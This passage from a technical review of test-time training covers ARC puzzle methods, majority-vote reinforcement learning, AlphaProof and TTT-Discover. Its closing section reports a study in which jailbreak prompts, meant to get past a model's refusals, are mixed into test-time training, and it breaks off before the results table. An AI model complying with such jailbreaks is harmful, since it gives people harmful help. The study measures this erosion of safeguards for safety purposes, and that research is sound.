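The full method solved 29 ARC tasks, while the fine-tuned model without it solved 5. (The paper prints these figures as percentages, but the drops it lists fit only if they are numbers of tasks.) Augmentation mattered most on ARC, where the method solved 16 fewer tasks without it. This is probably because the model can lower its loss by storing C's output grid in the adapter instead of learning a rule, which is much harder when the grid comes in 80 versions.

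The practice-task format mattered on both benchmarks. When the model trained on single pairs, with no other examples in the prompt, nearly all the gain on BIG-Bench Hard disappeared. This makes sense because the model answers the real question with examples in its prompt, and only the practice tasks train it to use them. The choice of loss mattered less, and the difference between 26 and 29 ARC tasks could be chance. Akyürek and colleagues also tuned their settings on the same 80 tasks, which probably raises the full method's score a little.

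The evaluation on all 400 tasks in the public validation set used 8-billion-parameter models. BARC, another group's system, supplied a second fine-tuned model and solutions it had found by writing programs.

| Fine-tuned model | Per-task training | Programs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | None | No | 18.3% |
| Their own | Full method | No | 47.1% |
| BARC's | BARC's simpler version | No | 39.3% |
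| BARC's | Full method | No | 53.0% |
| Their own | Full method | BARC's | 58.5% |
| BARC's | Full method | BARC's | 61.9% |

The last figure is close to the average human score of 60.2%. Adding programs helped because the two kinds of system tend to solve different tasks. BARC's model, with its own training method, solved only 42.2% of the tasks that the programs solved. With the full method it solved 73.5% of them, but the programs still added about nine points. On ARC Prize's semi-private tasks, the combined system scored 47.5%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that those tasks differ more from the training data, and warn that Llama may have seen the public tasks during pretraining.

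On BIG-Bench Hard, the average gain was 7.3 points, but results varied widely by task. Nine of the 27 tasks improved by at least five points, thirteen barely changed, and two got worse by more than two points. The largest gains, of 20 to 50 points, came on tasks such as closing a sequence of brackets correctly and choosing the funniest alteration of a name. Accuracy on evaluating Boolean expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. That task requires carrying out a computation in order, and the model answered without a chain of thought, as it did throughout this comparison. The results therefore show that per-task training beats examples in a prompt, but they don't show whether it beats a model that reasons before answering.

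### Sixteen versions of each puzzle

The 2024 competition went to the ARChitects, whose entry scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. MindsAI scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it didn't publish its code. The ARChitects' later paper measures their ingredients in sequence, which separates the effect of training from the effect of voting better than Akyürek and colleagues' comparison does. As Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, report, each addition raised the score on the 400 public tasks:

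| System | 3-billion-parameter Llama | 8-billion-parameter NeMo-Minitron |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + 64 training steps on the task's pairs | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one sample from each of 16 augmented versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + scoring by product of probabilities | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Per-task training accounted for about half of the total gain, and augmented answering for most of the rest. The team did not test the later steps without the training, so it isn't clear how well they would work alone. The training was lighter than Akyürek and colleagues', with a LoRA adapter of rank 32 and one item per step, and varying its settings made little difference. The team had first cut the model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, so that it reads a grid cell by cell instead of merging neighbouring digits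 into one token.

The depth-first search replaces random sampling. The program follows the model's predictions cell by cell, backs up to try alternatives, and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below a threshold, usually 9%. Suppose only three cells in a grid are uncertain, with two options each. The model gives the options probabilities of 60% and 40% for the first cell, 70% and 30% for the second, and 80% and 20% for the third. Four of the eight possible grids have a probability above 9% (33.6%, 22.4%, 14.4% and 9.6%), so the program returns those and does almost no computation on the others.

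The program then chooses among the candidates by scoring each one by product. It rotates each candidate and swaps its colours to match 16 new versions of the puzzle, then multiplies the probabilities that the model gives it in all of them. Suppose there are only three versions, and candidate 1 gets 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01 while candidate 2 gets 0.3 each time. The average favours candidate 1, by 0.37 to 0.30, but the product favours candidate 2, by 0.027 to 0.003. The model often gives a wrong grid a high probability in one version and a very low one in another, because it writes cells in a fixed order and may commit to an early cell before it has worked out a later one. With the 9% threshold, scoring by product solved 71.6% of the tasks, and scoring by the sum of the probabilities solved 66.6%.

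A wider search didn't help much. With the threshold at 0.5%, the right grid was among the candidates for 83.5% of the tasks instead of 76.0%, but the score rose only from 71.6% to 71.8% because the program had about nine times as many candidates to choose from.

Franzen and colleagues also tested the system on 1,000 unseen Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 53% of them. They skipped per-task training for Sudoku because every puzzle follows the same rules, which the model can learn in one round of fine-tuning.

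### NVARC and synthetic puzzles

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, the best 2024 systems scored in the low single digits on it. NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private tasks at a compute cost of $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new kind of model that fills in a grid in any order and revises its answer, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%.

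NVARC kept most of the ARChitects' 2024 method, including the training on each puzzle's pairs, but used a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3. The main change was in the earlier fine-tuning. The competition's time limit ruled out long chains of thought, so, according to NVIDIA, the team moved the complex reasoning into a pipeline that ran before the competition. In that pipeline, large open models broke puzzles into concepts and combined the concepts into new puzzles. NVARC's published repository contains 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented versions. After fine-tuning, the small model could recognise a familiar kind of rule and adapt to the details of the puzzle, instead of working out the rule from scratch.

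The synthetic data added at most about 20 points to NVARC's score. That was the total improvement over the 2024 systems, and it also includes the effects of a better base model and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model. NVARC's published material gives no score without the synthetic puzzles. Other evidence is mixed. The system in the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* also relied on synthetic data, with more than 2.3 million tasks built from symmetries, paths across a grid and cellular automata, because the public set of 1,120 tasks is too small to train a large model. Akyürek and colleagues, however, got better results after per-task training when they left out the puzzles that GPT-4 had written, some of which had no simple rule that they could find.

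Franzen and colleagues deliberately trained only on new examples of the official training tasks, because a large collection of ARC-like puzzles might contain the ideas that the hidden tasks test. Using such a collection is legitimate in a competition, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model learned a new rule from three examples.

### Networks that learn the puzzles from scratch

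The systems described so far all adapt a language model with billions of parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network with 7 million parameters and no language pretraining. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at the time.

TRM repeatedly revises a draft answer. It holds the question x, a current answer y and a set of working notes z, which are lists of numbers, not text. In each round, the network updates z several times from x, y and the old z, then updates y from the new z. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, so two layers can do the work of a much deeper network. TRM simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier design with two networks. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), later researchers have questioned whether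 the separate answer state is necessary.

TRM is related to test-time training because it learns each task's rule by training on the demonstration pairs, rather than reading them in a prompt. Training finds a separate embedding for each task, a list of 512 numbers that represents its rule, so TRM can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's pairs. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on the pairs from the evaluation tasks and the public training tasks in a single run.

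That run takes about 48 hours on four high-end graphics processors, roughly 32 times the compute that the 2025 competition allowed. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) tested whether most of the training could be done in advance. He trained a TRM on 1,280 public tasks for over 700,000 steps, and it scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. During the competition, he trained it for another 12,500 steps on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs, and it scored 6.67% on the semi-private set. The earlier training helped, since a TRM trained from scratch for 12,500 steps scores close to zero.

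McGovern also compared ways of doing the second stage. Training only the new embeddings scored near zero on held-out tasks, so the pretrained network did not already contain every operation that the new puzzles needed. A LoRA adapter also did badly. Updating all the weights worked best, contrary to the usual practice with large models. This is probably because a network this small has little spare capacity for an adapter to redirect.

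These scores are noisy. On 120 tasks, 6.67% is eight puzzles, and resubmitting the same pretrained model with small changes gave scores from 3.33% to 6.67%. A model pretrained for twice as long on slightly more data scored 4.25%, which may not be a real difference. One pretrained only on hard tasks scored 1.27%, which suggests that the easier tasks add useful variety. The 7 million parameter count excludes the separate embedding that TRM stores for every augmented version of every task. With 1,000 tasks and 1,000 versions of each, these embeddings total 512 million numbers.

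The extreme case is CompressARC, a model with 76,000 parameters described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025). For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains only on that puzzle, with the answer removed. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

CompressARC relies on the idea that the best explanation of some data is the shortest one, known as the minimum description length principle. Storing a 10-by-10 grid cell by cell, with ten possible colours, takes 100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332 bits. Three output grids take about 1,000 bits. A rule such as "fill every closed shape with blue" takes far fewer, because it reproduces all three from their inputs. The training therefore minimises a sum of two costs:

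description length ≈ bits to specify the network and its internal code + bits to correct its errors on the known grids

The first term is large if the network memorises the grids, and the second is large if it ignores them. The solution with the smallest sum is often the real rule, and the network fills in the missing grid by applying that rule to the test input. Liao and Gu showed that a standard training loss for variational autoencoders, a type of neural network, approximates this sum, so gradient descent can replace a search through programs.

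CompressARC has no pretraining, but its architecture has built-in assumptions. It is equivariant, which means that if a puzzle's colours or orientation change, the output changes in the same way. Large models have to learn this from augmented data. CompressARC scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that such general assumptions are of limited help when the rules are more intricate. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) describes a design between the two extremes, which treats the grids as pictures, trains an image model from scratch on ARC data alone, and then fine-tunes it on each new task's examples.

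### Why a temporary update can beat a fixed model

*Specialization After Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that extra training helps even when the test question resembles the model's earlier training data and the extra training uses only such data. The reason is less obvious here than for a puzzle unlike anything the model has met, and the paper attributes the benefit to a shortage of capacity. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has internal features, so several concepts share each feature, and a single set of weights has to compromise between them.

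Suppose, for example, that a feature equals 1 both when an object touches the border of a grid and when it is the largest object. The right output is 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The model multiplies the feature by a weight w, so its squared error is (w − 1)² in the first situation and w² in the second. If the two are equally common, the best single weight is 0.5, with an error of 0.25 in both. In a puzzle where only the border matters, a few gradient steps can move w to 1 and reduce the error to 0. In a puzzle about the largest object, that same weight would give an error of 1, four times the error with w = 0.5. The adapted weights are therefore useful only for the task they were trained on.

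Hübotter and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised linear model. With d₁ concepts and d₂ features, they construct a case in which the error of the single global model is

global error = 1 − d₂/d₁

on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 4,096 concepts and 512 features, the error is 0.875, so the global model is barely better than useless. The error of a model trained only on k examples close to the question is at most proportional to

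σ² × s × ln(d₁/s) / k

where s is the number of concepts active in any one input and σ² is the amount of noise in the labels. The total number of concepts now matters only through a logarithm. With s = 16, doubling d₁ from 4,096 to 8,192 raises the limit by an eighth, and doubling the number of examples halves it. The proof assumes that the nearby examples all depend on the same few concepts. The team checked this with images, by training a second network to break a model's features into separate concepts. About 180 concepts were active among the 50 images closest to a test image, but a classifier limited to about 40 of them did just as well.

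The measured gains were much smaller than the theory's extreme case might suggest. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, retraining the last layer of a classifier on the 50 training images most similar to each test image raised accuracy from 78.33% to 79.39%. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 98.57% to 99.01%. Digit classifiers adapted to single images became so specialised that their accuracy on the whole test set fell to 36.38%, which is a good reason to discard an adapter after use. Training language models on 50 similar passages from a large text collection, with one gradient step for each passage, also improved predictions, but larger models improved less.

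This effect should be weakest in the strongest models, because larger models have to compromise less. It also differs from the effect on ARC, where the examples contain information the model didn't have. That difference probably explains why per-task training more than doubled scores on ARC but added about a point on ImageNet. In both cases, the model loses some general ability and gets better at one narrow task.

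### Too few examples, overfitting and missing concepts

Augmentation multiplies the training items without adding much information. The 240 items in the earlier calculation come from three pairs, and if none of those pairs shows what happens when two falling cells meet an obstacle, none of the 240 items does either. With only two pairs, each practice task shows a single example, and the second term of the loss disappears because there is no second demonstration to predict. More examples help only if they are relevant. When Hübotter and colleagues varied the number of neighbouring images, accuracy was highest at a middle value, because a small group is noisy and a large one brings in unrelated concepts. For a task with no solved examples, the model would have to train on its own attempts.

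These experiments show clear overfitting, in which a model fits its training items without learning what they have in common. After training on the 50 neighbouring images, the ImageNet classifiers were right on 95.19% of the neighbours but 79.39% of the test images. TRM also overfits heavily, although its accuracy on new grids kept rising slowly as training continued. McGovern tried to reduce this with smaller batches and randomised starting embeddings, but neither helped. Overfitting seems to be a smaller problem with a large pretrained model, a small adapter and a few dozen or a few hundred steps, judging by how little the ARChitects' scores depended on their settings.

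A model can also learn to produce the right answer but fail to select it. McGovern's TRM had the right grid among its augmented predictions for more than 20% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks in some runs, but majority voting put it in the top two for at most about 10%. The network's built-in signal for when an answer is finished might have helped to choose among the predictions, but it was unreliable on new tasks.

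Test-time training has the most trouble when the base model lacks a concept the task needs. A few hundred steps on three example pairs seem to recombine what the model already knows more than they teach it anything new. Hübotter and colleagues got nearly the full benefit on handwritten digits by updating only the last layer, which can reweight existing features but can't create new ones. On ARC, the same per-task training took Akyürek and colleagues' own fine-tuned model to 47.1% and BARC's to 53.0%, so the better starting model added about six points. The 2024 systems' very low scores on ARC-AGI-2 fit this explanation, since they adapted to each puzzle the same way as before but had never trained on rules that difficult.

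## Training on the model's own attempts at a task

An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, so a system can hide one of them and train on it. Most hard tasks, such as solving a competition problem, settling an open question in mathematics or speeding up a piece of code, come with neither solved examples nor an answer. The model can still make attempts and learn from them by reinforcement learning if there is a signal of which attempts are good. That signal can come from agreement among the attempts, a proof checker or a program that measures the result. One recent method trains on the attempts without scoring them.

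### Majority answers as labels

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) uses majority voting to train a model on questions that have no answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model write 64 responses to a question and take the most common final answer as the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. They then train the model on half of the responses with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, to make the rewarded responses more probable. The updated model answers again, and the cycle repeats with a new vote.

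TTRL trains one set of weights on a set of similar, unlabelled test questions, so someone with only one question can't use it in this form. It repeats the 2024 AIME questions 80 times and generates 64 responses to each question every time, or 5,120 per question in total. The table shows accuracy before and after a separate training run on each benchmark. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
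|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% | – |

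The gains in mathematics are large, but the starting scores of the two Qwen2.5-Math models probably understate their mathematical ability. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that something other than difficulty held it back. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of those problems. These are base models, which have had little or no training in answering questions, so part of the gain is probably from learning to stop and state an answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which already had that training, gained much less.

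Majority voting gives some of the gain without any training. Before Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on AIME, its majority answer was right on about 37% of the questions, while a single response was right on 12.9%. Training raised the single-response figure to 40.2%, so on this benchmark it mostly taught the model to give the answer that a vote would have chosen. On AMC, the smaller Qwen model's average single-response accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its original majority vote. Training can exceed the original vote because the model's votes produce better labels for further training as it improves.

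Two other results suggest that the model learned something general. On MATH-500, accuracy during training rose almost as fast with majority labels as with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, which wouldn't happen if the model had only memorised its most common answer to each question.

### How a wrong majority gains votes

Suppose the right answer to a question is 204. Among 64 responses, 10 give 180, 6 give 204, and the other 48 are scattered over different wrong numbers. The vote picks 180 as the label. The 48 scattered responses get a reward of 0, as they would have with the correct label, so 75% of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call these cases lucky hits and use them to explain why TTRL works on hard questions. In the AIME run, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards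 were.

That 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. With the GRPO formula, the ten responses that gave 180 have an advantage of 2.32, and all the others, including the six right ones, have −0.43. Training therefore raises the probability of 180 and lowers that of 204. If each round of training multiplies the odds of 180 by 1.5, the shares change like this:

| Rounds of training | Share giving 180 (wrong) | Share giving 204 (right) |
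|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 21.7% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 4.6% |

At the start, another sample of 64 responses would have had about a 13% chance of putting 204 ahead of 180, and training would then have reinforced 204 instead. After five rounds, this is practically impossible. In ordinary majority voting, a wrong majority answer affects only one question, but in TTRL it also affects later votes and, through the changed weights, the answers to other questions.

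So the gains must come from questions where the vote is right, and from general improvements that carry over from them. TTRL therefore helps least where the model is weakest. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained almost nothing on GPQA, perhaps partly because it is multiple-choice with only four options, so wrong answers can't scatter widely.

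Several later papers try to make the label more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and its vote share grows, and uses tools to check answers before choosing a label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if the agreement is strong, and otherwise trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that keeping only the winning answer discards the rest of the sample, where a minority answer may come from better reasoning. There is still no good way to know in advance when a vote is trustworthy. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have documented both failures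 and outright collapse in TTRL, and the field lacks a formal account of when its labels are reliable.

### AlphaProof and variants of one theorem

A proof checker prevents wrong labels, but if the model never proves the theorem, every attempt earns a reward of zero and the model has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, avoids this problem by training on easier versions of the theorem.

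AlphaProof combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm and works in Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), its main training ran for several weeks before the competition. A fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching over possible proof steps, and trained on every proof it found, which helped it solve harder problems.

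During the contest, it ran the same loop on variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself, until it found a full solution. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the theorem is that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n. Possible variants are:

- n³ − n is divisible by 2
- n³ − n is divisible by 3
- n³ − n is divisible by 6 when n is even
- n³ − n is divisible by 12

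The first three variants are true and easier than the original, and the proofs of the first two together nearly prove the original. The last is false, since n = 2 gives 6, but the model can also train on its disproof. The search attempts each variant, Lean checks the proofs, and the model trains on the valid ones. This makes the model more likely to propose the kinds of steps these problems need, and so more likely to prove the original theorem when it tries again.

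*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes the variants as a targeted curriculum of easier problems. Choosing them is difficult because the model learns nothing from variants that are too easy and never succeeds on variants as hard as the original.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28 points.

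AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others, while human contestants get two sessions of 4.5 hours. The quick one was probably the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved in 19 seconds, so AlphaProof's three solutions probably all took much longer. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, which removed a source of error that a fully automatic system would face.

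The announcement doesn't separate the effect of training during the contest from that of a longer search with fixed weights. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum a few days later (Rute and Josephson, 2024), Jason Rute said he expected such training to be much more efficient than existing approaches once a system spends hours or days on one problem, but he was still waiting for a comparison. He knew of only one earlier paper that had used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem, on a system called TacticZero. Training on variants is also not the only way to solve Olympiad problems. Chollet and colleagues note that AI reasoning systems reached gold-medal level in 2025.

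### TTT-Discover and a single best solution

For many problems in science and engineering, nobody knows the best answer, but a program can measure how good any answer is. TTT-Discover, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains a model on one such problem to find a single solution better than any known one. So it doesn't matter if the model's average attempt is poor or if the trained model is useless for anything else.

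The system starts with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a LoRA adapter of rank 32. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program picks eight earlier solutions from a store of past attempts.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each one, which makes 512 in total.
3. An evaluator runs each attempt and returns a score, such as the speed of a piece of code. Invalid attempts score 0.
4. The program adds the new solutions to the store and takes one gradient step on all 512 attempts.

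A full run of 50 steps produces 25,600 attempts. They average 16,000 tokens each, for a total of about 410 million tokens, and the run costs about $500.

Two parts of the design serve the aim of finding one best solution. The program chooses which earlier solutions to extend with a formula much like PUCT, but the value of a solution is the highest score among the attempts made directly from it, not the average. The training objective favours the best attempts as well. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. TTT-Discover gives attempt a, with reward R(a), the weight

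w(a) = e^(βR(a)) / average of e^(βR) over the group

and then uses w(a) − 1 as the advantage, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model.

If four attempts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their advantages relative to the average are −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3, so training neither encourages nor discourages the two middle attempts. With β = 10, the new formula gives −0.99, −0.82, −0.82 and +2.63 before the penalty, so training discourages the middle attempts almost as much as the worst one and reinforces only the best. If β is too large early in a run, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small later, slight differences between good solutions have no effect. The program therefore adjusts β for each starting solution.

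Yuksekgonul and colleagues report results for every problem they tried. The table compares TTT-Discover's results with the best known when they wrote and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
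| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix code for an Nvidia H100, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Attention code for an AMD MI300X, microseconds | lower | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest, fishing-net design | higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
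| AtCoder contest, production planning | higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

It also beat the standard method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. It did not set a record on the second autocorrelation inequality or the AMD code, and it only matched the best known solutions to a circle-packing problem.

The results are impressive for about $500 a problem, but the margins vary a lot. The matrix code is 15% faster than the best human version on Nvidia's H100 processor and more than twice as fast on the older A100. In the fishing-net contest, the run beat the best human by 65 points in 567,000, and it started from a program that would already have placed fifth. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling alone beat the previous record, so a newer model and a large budget account for part of the gain.

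Some of the scores also only approximate the real goal. The organisers of the matrix-code competition found the winning code correct under their rules but warned that its low-precision arithmetic could cause numerical problems in real use. A biologist who reviewed the gene-activity result pointed out that a better benchmark score may not lead to better biology.

The matrix-code problem gives the clearest evidence of what the training contributes, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran variants with the same number of attempts. They measured runtimes with their own evaluator, so the results differ slightly from the official ones.

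| Training | Extends earlier solutions | Best runtime, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| On the average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Favouring the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| On the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favouring the best attempts, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Favouring the best attempts, adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |

Training had almost no effect when every attempt started from scratch. Plain search, which extends earlier solutions, cut the runtime by more than 60%. Adding training cut the runtime by another 42%, but only when training favoured the best attempts. Without training, the search did not beat the best human code, which took 1,371 microseconds. These are single runs on one problem, so the smaller differences could be luck. The benefit was smaller on the gene-activity problem. On one of that problem's two test datasets, TTT-Discover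 scored 0.71 and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that searches with fixed weights, scored 0.70. OpenEvolve was also at a disadvantage because its long prompts left the model too little room to finish many of its attempts.

Results also depend on the base model. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover reached 0.380932 on the Erdős problem, worse than the larger model's result with independent sampling.

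The method needs a score that rises gradually as attempts improve. If an evaluator returns only right or wrong, as a proof checker does, all failed attempts get the same score. AlphaProof's variants address this problem. Training a large model for every problem also takes more compute than sampling from it. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) therefore trains only a small guidance model, which proposes high-level changes to a solution, and leaves the large model that writes the solutions unchanged.

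### Learning from failed programs

Program search on ARC puzzles produces many attempts that are scored exactly on the demonstration pairs. Most of them fail, but they can still be useful as training data. A program that produces the wrong output grids is a correct solution to a different puzzle, with the same input grids and the program's outputs as the answers, so every program that runs yields a solved example.

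SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, alternates between search and training. A language model writes and revises programs in an evolutionary search like Berman's, and SOAR then fine-tunes the model on the record of that search so that it writes better programs in the next round. It needs no human-written solutions or special programming language for the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues, whose competition gave the paper second prize, credit it with improving open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 "by up to 52%". That figure is probably the share of puzzles the best version solved, not the size of the gain, so it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning added to the search.

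A model can also write its own practice task. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents that choose a software tool for each request. The system compares the model's scores for the two most likely tools. If the scores are far apart, such as 0.90 and 0.05, the model answers immediately. If they are close, such as 0.48 and 0.41, the system treats the request as uncertain, and the model writes one similar request with a solution. It trains a LoRA adapter on that example, answers the original request and then goes back to its original weights.

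This raised accuracy by an average of 5.48 percentage points over four benchmarks, with gains between 4.26 and 6.05 points. A single self-written example can't contain facts the model didn't have. Acikgoz and colleagues explain the gain as sharpening, in which training makes the model more likely to use knowledge it already has but doesn't reliably apply. The same explanation fits most of TTRL's gains. It also implies that such training won't help if the model confidently picks the wrong tool, because the system never marks that request as uncertain.

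### TTT-Consolidate and eight attempts in one adapter

All of these methods need to identify, or at least guess, which attempts are good. TTT-Consolidate (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*) instead trains on every attempt equally, including the wrong ones. The idea is that a failed solution often contains useful steps, such as a correct formula or a case correctly ruled out. Majority voting discards these steps because it uses only the final answers.

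The system collects eight attempts at a question and fine-tunes a LoRA adapter to make the text of all eight more probable:

loss = −Σ ln p(attempt | question), summed over the eight attempts

The adapted model then writes a new solution from the question alone, without the attempts. Training takes about two seconds on one high-end graphics processor.

Naively training on these attempts would mostly teach the model to repeat its mistakes, so the adapter first goes through meta-training. A gradient step on the same attempts teaches different things to adapters with different starting weights, so meta-training adjusts the starting weights until the adapted model tends to write a correct solution. It used problems from a collection of 12,810, each with several groups of attempts, most of them wrong, and reference solutions from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. Learning from eight wrong attempts,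 Qwen3-1.7B solved 5.0% of the AIME 2026 problems with an ordinary, untrained starting adapter and 26.7% with the meta-trained one.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ten benchmarks, eight in mathematics and two in science. They built two sets of attempts for the problems, one in which all eight attempts were wrong and one in which at most three were right. These are the average accuracies with Qwen3-1.7B:

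| Method | All eight wrong | At most three right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 22.7% |
| Model reads all eight attempts, then reasons | 13.0% | 25.8% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| One chain of up to 16,000 tokens, without the attempts | 28.5% | 28.5% |

When all eight attempts are wrong, TTT-Consolidate recovers a right answer in nearly a quarter of cases, far more often than the model does by reading the attempts in its prompt. But the model does better if it ignores the attempts and thinks for longer. The 16,000-token chain beat TTT-Consolidate by 4.9 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter one, although the larger model's individual scores average out to a gap of about six points. With up to three right attempts, TTT-Consolidate beat the chain by about 7 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger.

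The comparison with extended thinking doesn't use equal compute. By the rough formula of two operations per parameter per token, a 16,000-token chain from the smaller model takes about 54 trillion operations. Wu and colleagues count 1,050 trillion to produce and consolidate the eight attempts, about 19 times as many. A vote over many extended chains would be a fairer comparison, but they didn't test it. Their comparison with voting at matched compute used the set where at most three of eight attempts were right, and voting usually fails on such a set by design. They justify this choice by noting that a simple vote is enough when at least half the attempts are right. That is reasonable, but it makes the results weak evidence about ordinary questions, where nobody knows how many attempts are right.

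A test by Wu and colleagues gives better evidence that the method uses the reasoning in the attempts. They took sets where most attempts were right and swapped the final answers, so that the most common answer became wrong while the reasoning stayed the same. Methods that put the attempts in the prompt lost up to 64 points on a benchmark, so they had mostly been relying on the most common answer. TTT-Consolidate lost 5 to 17 points. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each of eight attempts and took a vote over the eight new solutions. This scored 10.3 points lower than one adapter trained on all eight attempts, so the attempts seem to complement one another.

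With the smaller model, average accuracy across three benchmarks also rose from 15.2% with two wrong attempts to 26.5% with sixteen. Replacing the model solutions in meta-training with reinforcement learning added 4.6 points when all the attempts were wrong, which would roughly close the gap to extended thinking.

### Effects on refusals

Training a model to agree with itself on mathematics could also change how it behaves on other requests. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested this for TTRL on five small Qwen and Llama models in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained each model on AMC questions and then sent it jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past its refusals. A second model judged how often it complied with the harmful requests.

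Training on mathematics alone changed the compliance rate by no more than three percentage points in most cases. The one large change was an improvement, from 35% to 5% for Llama-3.2-3B on the WildJailbreak set.

The result was different when the training questions included jailbreak prompts, as they could if a system trained on whatever its users sent. Khattar and colleagues added 60% as many jailbreak prompts as there were AMC questions. The table shows compliance before and after training for WildJailbreak prompts.

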